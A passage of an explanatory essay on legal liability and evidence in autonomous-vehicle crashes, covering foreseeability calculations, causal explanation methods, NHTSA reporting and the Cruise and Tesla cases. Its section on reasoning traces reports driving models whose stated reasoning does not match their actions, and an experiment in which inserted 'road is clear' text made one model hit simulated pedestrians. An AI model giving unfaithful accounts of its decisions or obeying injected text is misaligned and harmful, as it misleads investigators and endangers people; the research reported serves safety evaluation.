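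The arithmetic still needs two corrections. One concerns the probability. Kraus and colleagues define it as the chance that a *reasonable* AV would end up in the accident. Read literally, this means that if a reasonable AV would always have avoided the child, the probability is zero and the real AV's failure to do so was unforeseeable. A claimant's strongest case would become the weakest. What matters is how much the precaution would have reduced the risk:

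$$B<(P_{\text{without}}-P_{\text{with}})\times L$$

The highway burden also needs correcting. Kraus and colleagues write that stopping would *potentially* kill the passengers, but their figure of 1,914,000 is more than the full cost of one death, as if the death were certain. They don't break the figure down. If 45,000 of it is for delay and other costs and the rest is for one death, the burden should include the cost of that death multiplied by its probability. Given their expected loss for the child, the result would change to "foreseeable" if the chance of killing a passenger were below about 46%. Most rear-end collisions kill nobody, so a realistic probability could well reverse their conclusion.

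The last few seconds are also not the only time to take precautions. The neighbourhood AV was speeding before the ball appeared. Four seconds before the crash, Kraus and colleagues give a 100% chance of no accident, but a careful driver on a residential street slows down because there is always a small chance that a child will run out. Suppose driving at the limit on one street costs a delay worth 5 cents and reduces the chance of killing a child by one in ten million. The reduction in expected loss is

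$$\frac{1{,}869{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000}\approx0.19$$

or about 19 cents, so the AV should slow down. The formula can handle very unlikely events, but only if the analyst doesn't round their probability down to zero.

The same calculation applies to the maker's decisions, which matter more in court. Suppose it costs a company $500,000 to train and test its AVs to slow down for balls, and without the change it expects 0.4 deaths over the life of the fleet. The expected loss is $747,600, so the company should make the change. For a company with a quarter as many cars, the expected loss is $186,900, so under the formula it would not be liable for skipping the change. Few juries would accept that a child's safety depends on the size of the fleet. The council's figures include only economic costs, so a higher value for a life would make both companies liable, but a company with a small enough fleet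 would still avoid liability.

A company that writes this calculation down also takes a risk. Marchant and Bazzi list a manufacturer's own cost-benefit analysis among the things that turn jurors against the manufacturer.

Kraus and colleagues present their paper as a call for research, not a finished method. They accept that burden, probability and loss must be in comparable units, that the burden should change over time, and that nobody has a dataset of accidents with agreed answers about foreseeability. Legal professionals and AV experts might disagree about whether an accident was foreseeable. Without agreed answers to check it against, a precise ratio such as 42 to 1 can look more objective than the judgements behind it.

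But they go too far when they suggest that an AV that isn't liable has made a legally acceptable choice. If an AV races past a school and narrowly misses a child, there is no injury to compensate, but its driving is still unacceptable. The calculation is more useful for showing where two sides disagree. If the company's expert says the chance of a child appearing was one in a million and the claimant's says one in a hundred, the court at least knows what evidence it needs.

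### Compared with whom?

Every version of the test needs a reasonable actor. The UN rules use a competent and careful human driver. *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) proposes a similar standard for individual crashes. A company would be liable if its AV did worse at avoiding or reducing the harm than an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have done. If such a driver would have avoided the crash, the company couldn't defend itself by showing that its fleet is safer than human drivers on average.

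This standard's main advantage is that courts already know how to apply it, having judged human drivers for over a century. A claimant also doesn't need to find the flaw in the software. But the standard may be too lenient for a machine. Kraus and colleagues point out that an AV can predict some events better than a person, for example during high-speed manoeuvres, so it may deserve more blame when it fails. If an AV's lidar detects a pedestrian in the dark whom no human driver could have seen, it would be strange to excuse the AV for hitting them.

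Kraus and colleagues therefore propose a reasonable *AV* as the standard. They note that this standard would sometimes be more lenient, because an AV may struggle with social cues, such as a cyclist trying to make eye contact before crossing. That leniency is a weakness, because their method treats any situation a reasonable AV can't handle as unforeseeable for all AVs, and so clears the one that crashed. A shortcoming shared by the whole industry would then become a defence, even though the cyclist did what works with human drivers.

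Hand himself rejected a defence of this kind in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that sailed into a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but he held that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a company whose AVs can't interpret cyclists' signals could make the AVs slow down near cyclists, or keep them off streets where people cycle until they can interpret the signals.

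The best standard is probably that an AV should do at least as well as a careful human driver, and better where its sensors and computing power reasonably allow. The UN wording, "at least", permits the higher requirement. The comparison with human drivers is easier to test, because researchers can observe careful drivers, whereas the only reasonable AVs available for comparison are those the industry has built.

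### What intentions and counterfactuals can add

Researchers have not yet tested whether policy graphs, the intention quotient or soid can establish foreseeability, so their value for this has to be inferred from how they work.

A policy graph built from recordings of careful human drivers could help show what an AV should have anticipated. It would show how often a child followed a ball into the road and how often the drivers slowed down before any child appeared. If nearly all of them slowed down, the hazard was foreseeable to an ordinary driver. This would take far more data than nuScenes, which may not include a single ball. A graph of the AV's own driving would show only whether it usually slows down for balls, and if it usually doesn't, that doesn't prove that balls are unimportant.

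The intention quotient provides a better estimate of what a precaution could have achieved. The gap between the car's own collision probability and the lowest achievable one is the reduction in risk that the corrected Hand formula requires. In the earlier example, these probabilities were 0.30 and 0.05. If every collision were fatal, the most careful policy would reduce the expected loss by

$$(0.30-0.05)\times1{,}869{,}000=467{,}250$$

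An investigator could then ask whether the delay and danger to others from that policy would have outweighed this. However, the result depends on a model of pedestrian behavior that already includes the chance that the child appears, which is the most disputed part of foreseeability.

With soid, an investigator could ask whether the program would have slowed down for a ball at any distance within a given range while no child was visible. If not, the AV had no response to the warning. The answer would show how the AV used the information it had, but the investigator would still need a human or AV standard to decide whether it should have done more.

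Counterfactual tests may be more useful for deciding what the maker should have anticipated. If the software in the balloon case misreads a light whenever any round green object is behind it, ordinary testing would probably have revealed the fault. If it misreads the light only with one shade of green, at one angle and in low sun, the maker has a better excuse. The range of situations in which the software fails is evidence of how easily the maker could have found the fault. For large neural networks, investigators would have to estimate that range by simulation. A maker that could have run counterfactual tests cheaply before release will find it harder to justify not doing so.

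Policy graphs could also help show whether the maker could have foreseen the harm, by revealing that a failure was part of a pattern. If the maker's cars had often driven past balls without slowing down, its own recordings contained a warning. An analyst should use only journeys recorded before the crash, because a pattern that appears only in later data is no evidence of what the maker could have known when it put the car on the road.

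## Do explanations identify the real cause of a decision?

A plausible explanation can name the wrong cause. Suppose a driving model slows down near a crosswalk and generates the sentence "slowing for the pedestrian". If an engineer erases the pedestrian from the camera images and reruns the model, and the car slows just as much, then the pedestrian did not cause the braking. The cause may instead have been the car's falling speed over the previous second.

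Anyone can read an explanation and judge whether it is plausible, but finding out whether it is true requires changing the supposed cause and seeing what happens, or having a model good enough to predict the result.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a car that drives through an intersection on a green light, past a parked car and a pedestrian waiting at the crosswalk.

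- *Association* concerns what occurs together. How often does the car drive on when the light is green?
- *Intervention* concerns the effect of a change. What would the car do if the light turned red?
- *Counterfactual* questions concern one occasion. Given that the car did drive on, would it still have done so if the light had been red?

Answers at one level don't settle questions at the next. Suppose it rains on 20% of a car's journeys. The car drives slowly on 90% of wet journeys and 10% of dry ones, and umbrellas have no effect on it. Umbrellas are visible on 80% of wet journeys and 5% of dry ones. Among the journeys with umbrellas, the share of slow ones is

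$$P(\text{slow}\mid\text{umbrella})=\frac{0.2\times0.8\times0.9+0.8\times0.05\times0.1}{0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.05}=0.74$$

Among journeys without umbrellas it is only 0.14, so an analyst with nothing but recordings might conclude that umbrellas slow the car down. If someone put umbrellas on the street in all weathers, which Pearl writes as $do(\text{umbrella})$, the share would be

$$P(\text{slow}\mid do(\text{umbrella}))=0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1=0.26$$

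which is the same as with no umbrellas at all.

A crash investigator usually needs the counterfactual level, meaning what the car would have done in that particular crash if something had been different. A car may stop at 98% of red lights, but if low sun was blinding its camera on the day of the crash, it would probably have driven through a red light too, so the 98% figure would mislead the investigator.

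### The right type of output

Priyadershi and colleagues use these levels to judge which kinds of explanation could meet their 19 criteria, which come from AMLAS, a guide to assuring the safety of machine learning, and from the standards ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262. They scored six methods:

- SHAP, which ranks inputs by their contribution to a result;
- GradCAM, which produces heatmaps;
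- counterfactual examples;
- structural causal models, which are diagrams of causes and effects with an equation for each effect;
- causal tracing, a related causal method; and
- written reasoning traces.

A method gets 2 points for a criterion if its type of output contains what the criterion requires, 1 if it does so partly, and 0 if it can't. For each stage in the life of a vehicle, the researchers compare the best causal method with the best of the others:

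$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{best causal score}-\text{best other score}}{\text{maximum score}}$$

They consider causal methods necessary where the gap between the scores of causal and non-causal methods is at least 30%. Incident investigation has four criteria, so the maximum score is 8. Structural causal models score 8 and the best non-causal method scores 4, a gap of 50%.

That figure is a difference in points that the researchers assigned, so it doesn't mean that causal methods find the right cause 50% more often. Priyadershi and colleagues call a method "admissible" when it produces the right type of output, even if the content is wrong. This is unrelated to admissibility in court, which depends on the rules of evidence.

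### A test on 1,996 driving clips

To see what the methods produce in practice, the researchers took 1,996 real driving clips and disturbed the input to one of NVIDIA's driving models in seven ways: brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and blocked sensors. They applied each disturbance at several strengths, producing 39 disturbed versions of every clip, and then fitted a structural causal model to the results.

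The causal model linked only three of the seven disturbances (brightness, darkness and noise) to changes in the car's path. Fog appeared only under a looser statistical threshold, and the other three never appeared. Yet a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed that all seven had an effect. Inferring the disturbance from its later effects gave the right answer 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than always guessing the most common answer (30.8%).

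SHAP performed better than its score for output type suggests. The researchers examined "silent failures", in which the end of the path moved by more than a metre but the reasoning trace stayed the same. SHAP ranked the actual disturbance among its top five inputs in 52.9% of the matched cases. In one case, excessive brightness shifted the path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, while the causal model identified a later symptom instead.

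Priyadershi and colleagues compared clean clips with the same clips after adding disturbances. This was an experiment at Pearl's intervention level, although they describe it as correlational. It worked better than the fitted causal model because it tested each cause directly. After a real crash, investigators wouldn't know which disturbance to test, so they would have to rerun the software with each plausible candidate.

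### How policy graphs would score

The study did not score policy graphs. The scores below apply its rule to them and are an inference, not one of its results.

| Criterion for incident investigation | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the fault | 0 | The graph contains situations and actions, but no parts of the system |
| Separate root cause from symptom | 0 | It records only what followed what |
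| Classify the trigger as known or unknown | 1 | It shows whether the situation had occurred before, but not whether it triggered the failure |
| Help revise the safety case | 1 | It gives failure rates for each situation, but no cause to repair |

The total is 2 out of 8. A more generous scorer might award a point for locating the fault, because a graph can narrow the search, but the total would still be below the best non-causal method's score of 4.

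The arrows in a policy graph make it look more causal than it is. They show that one situation followed another after a certain action, whereas an arrow in a structural causal model means that changing one thing would change another. A policy graph of the car in the umbrella example would show a higher probability of slow driving when umbrellas were present, and an analyst could easily interpret this as an intention to slow down for people with umbrellas.

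Policy graphs would probably be better for monitoring, because looking up a probability is fast and an action the vehicle rarely takes in a familiar situation is a useful warning.

### Reproducing a crash and preventing it

In a simulator, investigators can change the scene and don't need to fit a causal model first. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) rerun a simulated crash with different obstacles removed and record whether the car crashes in the same way, without looking inside the driving software.

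A *sufficient explanation* is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all other obstacles are removed. A *necessary explanation* is a set whose removal from the full scene prevents the crash. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set has the same effect.

In one example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient for the crash. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents the crash.

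The distinction between sufficient and necessary explanations could matter when several companies share the blame. Suppose a car's map and its sign reader both gave the wrong speed limit, and either error was enough to cause the crash. Correcting only one wouldn't have prevented the crash, so each supplier could argue that its own error made no difference. Each error is a sufficient explanation by itself, while the necessary explanation contains both.

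With 19 obstacles there are 524,288 possible sets, so Yaacov and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Remove 50 random groups of obstacles, one group at a time, and rerun the simulation for each.
2. Keep the groups whose removal changed the outcome, and discard any that contain a smaller such group.
3. Give each obstacle a "responsibility" score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group it belongs to. If that group is obstacles 1 and 3, each scores one half.
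4. Remove obstacles in order of their scores until the crash no longer happens, then look for a smaller set among them that also prevents it.

"Responsibility" here measures causal influence and has nothing to do with blame.

The researchers tested the method on 15 types of track in two driving simulators, with 100 crashes on each. They didn't allow it to remove the obstacle that the car hit, because that would have been a trivial answer. On average, it needed fewer simulations than an exhaustive search in every setting, but the saving varied, from 52 instead of 161 in one setting to 324 instead of 340 in another.

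They also used the explanations to find a similar scene in which the crash didn't happen. In the harder simulator, this succeeded more often than a random search or DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from previous simulations. The altered scenes were closer to the original in almost every setting.

The definition requires only a different outcome, so removing an obstacle would count as preventing the original crash even if it made the car crash into another obstacle. The explanations also identify only which parts of the scene mattered, not what went wrong in the software.

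Investigators could adapt the idea by considering what would have happened without a given software fault. For the Tempe crash, the erasure of Elaine Herzberg's movement history would be a necessary explanation of the collision if keeping that history would have led to a correct prediction. The one-second braking delay would not be a necessary explanation, because removing it alone would have slowed the impact but not prevented it.

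### Heatmaps that survive random weights

For neural networks, one early test of faithfulness was to destroy what a network had learned and check whether the explanation changed. Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025), in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, cite a 2018 study in which many heatmaps stayed the same after researchers randomised the network's weights or its training labels. A network with random weights has learned nothing about driving, so a heatmap that stays the same must depend mainly on something else, such as the outlines of objects in the image.

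Patapati and colleagues conclude that a model should generate its action and its reasons together, which they say "eliminates potential mismatches". Other researchers have since tested several models that generate reasons before or alongside the action, and found many mismatches between the two.

### Do reasoning traces match the driving?

A trace can fail by describing a different action from the one the car takes. Researchers test for this by comparing the trace with the car's path. A trace can also fail by describing the right action without having influenced it. To test for this, researchers replace the trace and generate the path again to see whether the path changes.

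Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without various inputs. In a simulation that applied the planned actions, a model with camera images and reasoning scored 92.4 out of 100, and a model with neither scored 92.5. Both also received the car's speed, recent movement and route as text. A model with images and reasoning but without that text scored 79.2. Inserting a contradictory decision into the reasoning made almost no difference.

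In another test, Song and colleagues reversed the left-right part of the car's recent movement. In every sample they inspected, the reasoning still supported the correct turn, while the planned path went the other way. But these results come from models the team trained, and other designs behave differently.

| Model | Does the trace match the action? | Does replacing the trace change the action? |
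|---|---|---|
| ORION | Mostly, for speed | Yes, but shuffled words work as well |
| AutoVLA | Yes, for direction, in 187 of 202 scenes | Slightly; deleting the text matters more |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | For direction, in only 71 of 155 scenes | Yes in two studies, no in a third |

In *VLADriveBench*, a study by Uber's AV researchers (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), ORION's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed agreed with its driving in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance. But when the researchers inserted a reasoning trace associated with braking, it had nearly the same effect on the path whether its words were shuffled or in order. Replacing the whole text with the repeated word "depicts" had almost twice the effect. The reasoning and the driving probably agree because both respond to the same images.

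Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, shows the reverse pattern. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserting text about a pedestrian or a car shortened the model's planned path, and inserting text telling it to accelerate lengthened the path. They also placed an obstacle in the simulation and inserted text saying the road was clear. The model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane, and it always stopped when no text was inserted. NVIDIA trained the model on real roads, so the unfamiliar simulator images may have made the text more influential than usual.

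*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) used recordings in the format that Alpamayo 1.5 normally receives and found a smaller effect. Reversing the decision in the text moved the path by about 0.64 metres on average, after allowing for the effect of rewording alone, while blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. Chembu and colleagues replaced the reasoning with contradictory versions and saw no change in the path, but they tried this on only one scene. The text therefore seems to influence Alpamayo 1.5 in some situations, by an amount that depends on what the cameras show.

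The 71 out of 155 in the table is also somewhat uncertain, because Manalu and colleagues compared the stated direction with the side on which the path ended. A nudge to the right on a road bending left could therefore have been counted as a contradiction. AutoVLA's sideways movements were much larger, so they are easier to classify.

They also edited the camera images to remove objects that the models had cited as reasons, such as a stopped truck. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging, but the new path didn't always match the new reasoning.

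A model that can answer questions about causes won't necessarily give a faithful trace of its own decision. Chembu and colleagues put 7,285 such questions to 13 models. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. The models' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how well they predicted the car's path.

### When the maker does the explaining

The faulty explanations discussed so far were wrong by accident. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers what happens when whoever gives the explanation benefits from a particular answer. Its main example is a bank that has refused a loan and must explain why to a customer who may challenge the decision. An AV maker facing a claim after a crash is in much the same position.

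Bordt and colleagues argue that a system's maker can shape the explanation without lying, by choosing among several reasonable methods, adjusting their settings, deciding which data to use for comparison, and designing the system itself with the explanation in mind. In their experiments, four standard methods gave markedly different explanations of the same prediction. In a well-known credit dataset, each person had more than 100 valid counterfactual explanations. A bank could give a customer the one involving income and omit one involving a more embarrassing factor.

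They go further and argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so an examiner can't show that the maker chose the wrong one. This is persuasive for rankings of inputs, because there are many defensible ways to divide credit among them. It is less persuasive for specific counterfactual questions. For example, there is an answer, even if it is hard to find, to whether Uber's software would have braked earlier if it had kept Herzberg's history. If 100 counterfactual statements are all true, the danger is that the maker will mention only one, but an opponent who can test the system can bring up the others.

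Whoever produces an intent-based explanation has similar choices to make. A company could describe situations in its own favour when building the policy graph, omit an unlawful desire from the list of desires, or raise the commitment threshold until an awkward intention disappeared, and each choice might look reasonable by itself.

### Fixing the method

A regulator could choose the explanation method and its settings before anyone knows the result. Bordt and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because many explanations depend on how the system responds to inputs that hardly ever occur. In one of their examples, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but the same method gave different explanations even for a case on which they agreed. A maker could therefore change the explanation without noticeably changing what the system does.

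Policy graphs are less exposed to this problem because the analyst builds them from what the vehicle did on the road. If the regulator fixes the situation descriptions, desires and threshold in advance, the maker can change the result only by changing how the car drives or selecting which recordings to hand over. The result would still show an association rather than a cause.

### Testing the system directly

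Bordt and colleagues prefer independent testing to the maker's explanations, which they argue become redundant once an examiner can feed the system new inputs and see its decisions. For an AV, this means replaying the crash with selected changes, as Yaacov and colleagues do in simulation. The examiner needs a working copy of the software and a suitable simulator, but not necessarily the source code, which soid requires.

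A crash involves so many inputs that an examiner needs some idea of which to change first, and the maker's explanation can provide it. Calling explanations "redundant" therefore goes a little too far for driving. For example, an examiner could test the two causes that Waymo suggested for its closed-lane incidents by replaying the incidents, first without the other hazards and then with the construction zone marked correctly in the software's data. The company's statement would then be a hypothesis that nobody has to take on trust.

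Replay works only if the examiner has the right version of the software and simulated sensors realistic enough to produce the same failure. Bordt and colleagues also leave open how much an examiner can establish this way, and whether examiners will have the resources to do it.

### Building the explanation in

The remaining option is to make the explanation part of the system. Bordt and colleagues expect simple models that people can read directly to be harder to manipulate, but they know of no research that tests this against a developer who wants to hide how the system works. People can't directly read driving models with billions of parameters, so developers try to train these models to produce reasoning traces that faithfully reflect how they make decisions.

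*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose the action. The researchers trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether each step of a driving model's reasoning fits the scene, the other steps and the final action, then rewarded the driving model for passing these checks. The driving model's faithfulness score was 4% higher than with the best existing training for consistency, and 18% higher than with training on path accuracy alone. It also responded 1.6 times as strongly to rare changes in a scene.

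These checks measure consistency, and Foutter and colleagues point out that a model could pass all of them without using its stated reasoning to choose its action. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, explains that generating long text is too slow for real-time driving, so some designs move the reasoning into the network's internal numbers, which leaves investigators no text to check.

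Greater faithfulness can also make a car less safe. Nguyen and colleagues note that ORION's driving is largely protected from mistakes in its reasoning text because it hardly depends on that text. Alpamayo 1.5's text has more influence on its driving, so an error in the text can contribute to a crash.

If the car securely stores a built-in trace as it drives, the manufacturer can't reword it after a crash, which is an advantage over an explanation written later. Investigators can then test the trace by replacing it with a contradictory one, rerunning the same moment and comparing the paths. If the path stays the same, the original trace is poor evidence of why the car drove as it did.

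## Can an injured person obtain the evidence and use it in court?

An expert who wants to replay a crash, or test a stored reasoning trace by replacing it, needs the car's sensor data and the exact software it was running. After a robotaxi injures a pedestrian, usually only the company has them. The pedestrian's lawyer has to find out what the car recorded, make the company hand it over, and persuade a court to consider it.

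### What the car keeps

UN vehicle rules require two kinds of recorder. *AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes* (Pattinson, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, 2024) describes them from a British claimant's point of view. An *event data recorder* (EDR) stores speed, acceleration, braking, steering, seat belt use and airbag deployment around the time of a crash. Cars with automated lane keeping also need a *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD), which records whether the person or the system was in control. The rules don't require a car to store video, sound, its location or signs of the driver's alertness.

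Neither device records why the software acted as it did. In Tempe, an EDR would have shown the car travelling at about 44 mph and hardly slowing before impact. To work out what had gone wrong, the NTSB used the changing labels and predicted paths in data from Uber's own driving system. EDRs also typically save only the last five seconds before a crash, but Uber's software first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact.

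An EDR may miss a gentle collision with a person altogether. Under US rules, the usual trigger is a change in speed of 8 km/h (5 mph) within 0.15 seconds. If a 2,200 kg car hits a 30 kg child at 6 mph and pushes the child along at its own speed, the impact slows the car by only

$$6\times\frac{30}{2{,}200+30}\approx0.08\text{ mph}$$

Even hard braking slows a vehicle by less than 3 mph in 0.15 seconds. Airbags and some pedestrian-protection devices can also trigger the recorder, but a slow impact may not set them off.

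In a thought experiment called the Molly problem, a girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when a self-driving car with nobody inside hits her, and there are no witnesses. The question is what the car should have recorded. *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a survey based on the problem. The researchers asked people about three things a car might do after a crash: stop, call the police and record the scene. They based these on human drivers' duties under the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic.

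Most people thought AVs should do all three, and most believed they would. They apparently didn't know that AVs at the time lacked some of these abilities and that the law might not require them. People judged a crash more harshly if the car couldn't do these things, even when this made no difference to the victim. They were also willing to pay for the equipment, but much less strongly than they preferred cars that had it. ITU takes this difference as a sign that regulation may be needed, because buyers alone won't make manufacturers install the equipment.

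These answers describe what the public expects, but a court would need more. A video of Molly lying in the road would prove that the car hit her, but it wouldn't show when the car detected her or what it predicted she would do.

The IEEE P7001 standard comes closer to what a court needs. As Pattinson and colleagues explain, it recommends a time-stamped log of the system's main inputs and outputs and the logic behind each high-level decision. Nobody can determine this logic for a complex neural network, so the standard suggests that the car periodically save all the network's connection strengths so investigators can rebuild the network. If the software stays fixed between updates, the company could instead archive one copy of each version and have the car log which version it was using. Storing the sensor data takes far more space, but investigators can't faithfully replay a crash without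 that data.

The standard is voluntary, though a court may treat it as a benchmark for what a careful company does. Robotaxi companies already record far more than an event data recorder does, because they need the data to improve their software. The main obstacle for people injured by their vehicles is obtaining that data.

### What the company tells the regulator

Some information becomes public without a lawsuit. Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required named companies to report certain crashes. The order covers an AV crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash involved, for example, a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days and the others monthly. NHTSA publishes the reports with some details removed.

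On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13850* (2026) reproduces the public version of Waymo's report. In it, a pedestrian came out from behind an SUV, the car braked hard, and its front made contact with the pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. The public version gives only one speed, 6 mph, and does not mention a child or a school.

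NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened an investigation into the crash, adds that the child was running towards the school during drop-off hours. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

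None of these documents explains why the car was travelling at 17 mph past double-parked vehicles at drop-off time. If Waymo's model used the same starting speed for the human driver, the comparison leaves out the possibility that a careful driver would already have slowed down. NHTSA opened its investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution, and it expects to examine the system's "intended behavior" near schools, or what Waymo designed it to do. Waymo's design documents and test results would be much better evidence of that than inferences from how the car drove.

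Companies can claim that three parts of a report are confidential: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Waymo left all three public in the Santa Monica report, where only a date and street names are missing from the text. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) found that Tesla had withheld the written account in 99.9% of its reports on partly automated cars, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none.

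According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a redaction shows only that the company has claimed confidentiality, not that NHTSA has accepted the claim. Consumer Reports (2026) objects that the rule lets companies hide details that could help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened. Lambert could still match some Tesla reports to crashes in the local news by city, vehicle and time. Such a match may help a family learn that the driver-assistance system was on, but not what it did.

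Even an unredacted report can be incomplete. Companies have to file before they have verified everything, and they must send NHTSA any new information they receive but don't have to look for it.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, which the company already knew about.

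California's DMV said that Cruise had also shown it video only up to the first stop, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it. Cruise employees who knew about the dragging had meant to rely on the video to show it, and didn't mention the dragging themselves.

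In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

An engineering review found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and therefore tried to pull over. "It moved to get out of the traffic" would have been a correct intent-based explanation of the dragging. By itself, this explanation would have made the car's behaviour sound sensible, because it omits the crucial fact that the software had not detected that a woman was under the car.

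### Getting the company's records

In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other before trial, a process called *discovery*. A judge can refuse a request that costs too much for what it is likely to add to the case, so the injured person has to explain why the records matter, which may be impossible without having seen them.

In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) describe a "Catch-22" in disputes over AI and other automated systems. They found that companies resist disclosure by arguing that the other side hasn't shown that it needs the evidence, and that trade secrets, users' privacy or the cost of producing the evidence justify withholding it anyway. Together, these arguments can end a case before anyone has examined the system.

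The study's clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence in criminal cases. Defendants asked for its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. In one California case, the court reasoned that the defence already understood the method from patents and published articles, but these sources don't reveal mistakes in the code.

A New Jersey court ordered disclosure in 2021, after the defence pointed to problems in a similar program called FST. An audit of FST's code had found an undocumented step that left out some DNA data and could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The defence knew this only because another court had ordered FST's code disclosed.

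A policy graph might help a crash victim obtain the company's logs. Suppose a cycling group has filmed a company's robotaxis passing hundreds of cyclists. An analyst could build a policy graph from the recordings to show that the cars regularly pass too closely at certain junctions. This would give a judge a specific reason to order the company to produce its logs from those junctions, though it wouldn't prove what caused a particular crash. The method may be more useful for obtaining evidence than as evidence at trial, because a request for discovery needs much less proof than a verdict.

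The injured person may also be able to rely on something other than the source code. Cen and colleagues argue that different kinds of access can often replace one another, and propose a test for judges based on relevance, necessity and proportionality. A company that won't release its code might offer its logs, internal test results or supervised testing. For a crash victim, a supervised replay would often be more useful than a copy of a neural network made up of billions of numbers.

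However, supervised access leaves the company in charge of the equipment. In the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the news publishers' lawyers could search its training data. The programs and search results on one machine were then deleted, and each side blamed the other. The newspaper said it had spent over 150 hours gathering the evidence.

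Data can also be lost before anyone asks for it. Pattinson and colleagues point out that a manufacturer may truthfully say it no longer has the video, because the law never required it to keep any. In the US, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, usually immediately after a serious injury. But if electronic data is lost, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume it was unfavourable to the company only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of it. Lawyers therefore have good reason to send a written demand soon after the crash that the company keep the sensor data and the software version.

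### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The outcome of the Miami case over Tesla's Autopilot depended partly on a dispute about missing data. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

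The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video that the car recorded just before the crash. Tesla repeatedly denied having this evidence, until the plaintiffs' forensic expert recovered it. The company said it had made an honest mistake. Few injured people could pay for an expert like this themselves, and a lawyer probably wouldn't advance the money unless the case already looked strong.

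The data helped the plaintiffs reconstruct the crash, but they also relied on evidence about Tesla. Their lead lawyer argued that the company had misled people by using the name "Autopilot" for a system that only assists a driver, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*.

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, 2025). The jury found the company 33% responsible and awarded $243 million, of which about $43 million was compensation and the rest punitive damages. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying the evidence "more than supports" it.

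The appeal could still change the result. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the court based this limit on the $43 million, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million. The attorneys general argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, which is unrelated to how the car made its decisions.

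### Disclosure in Europe

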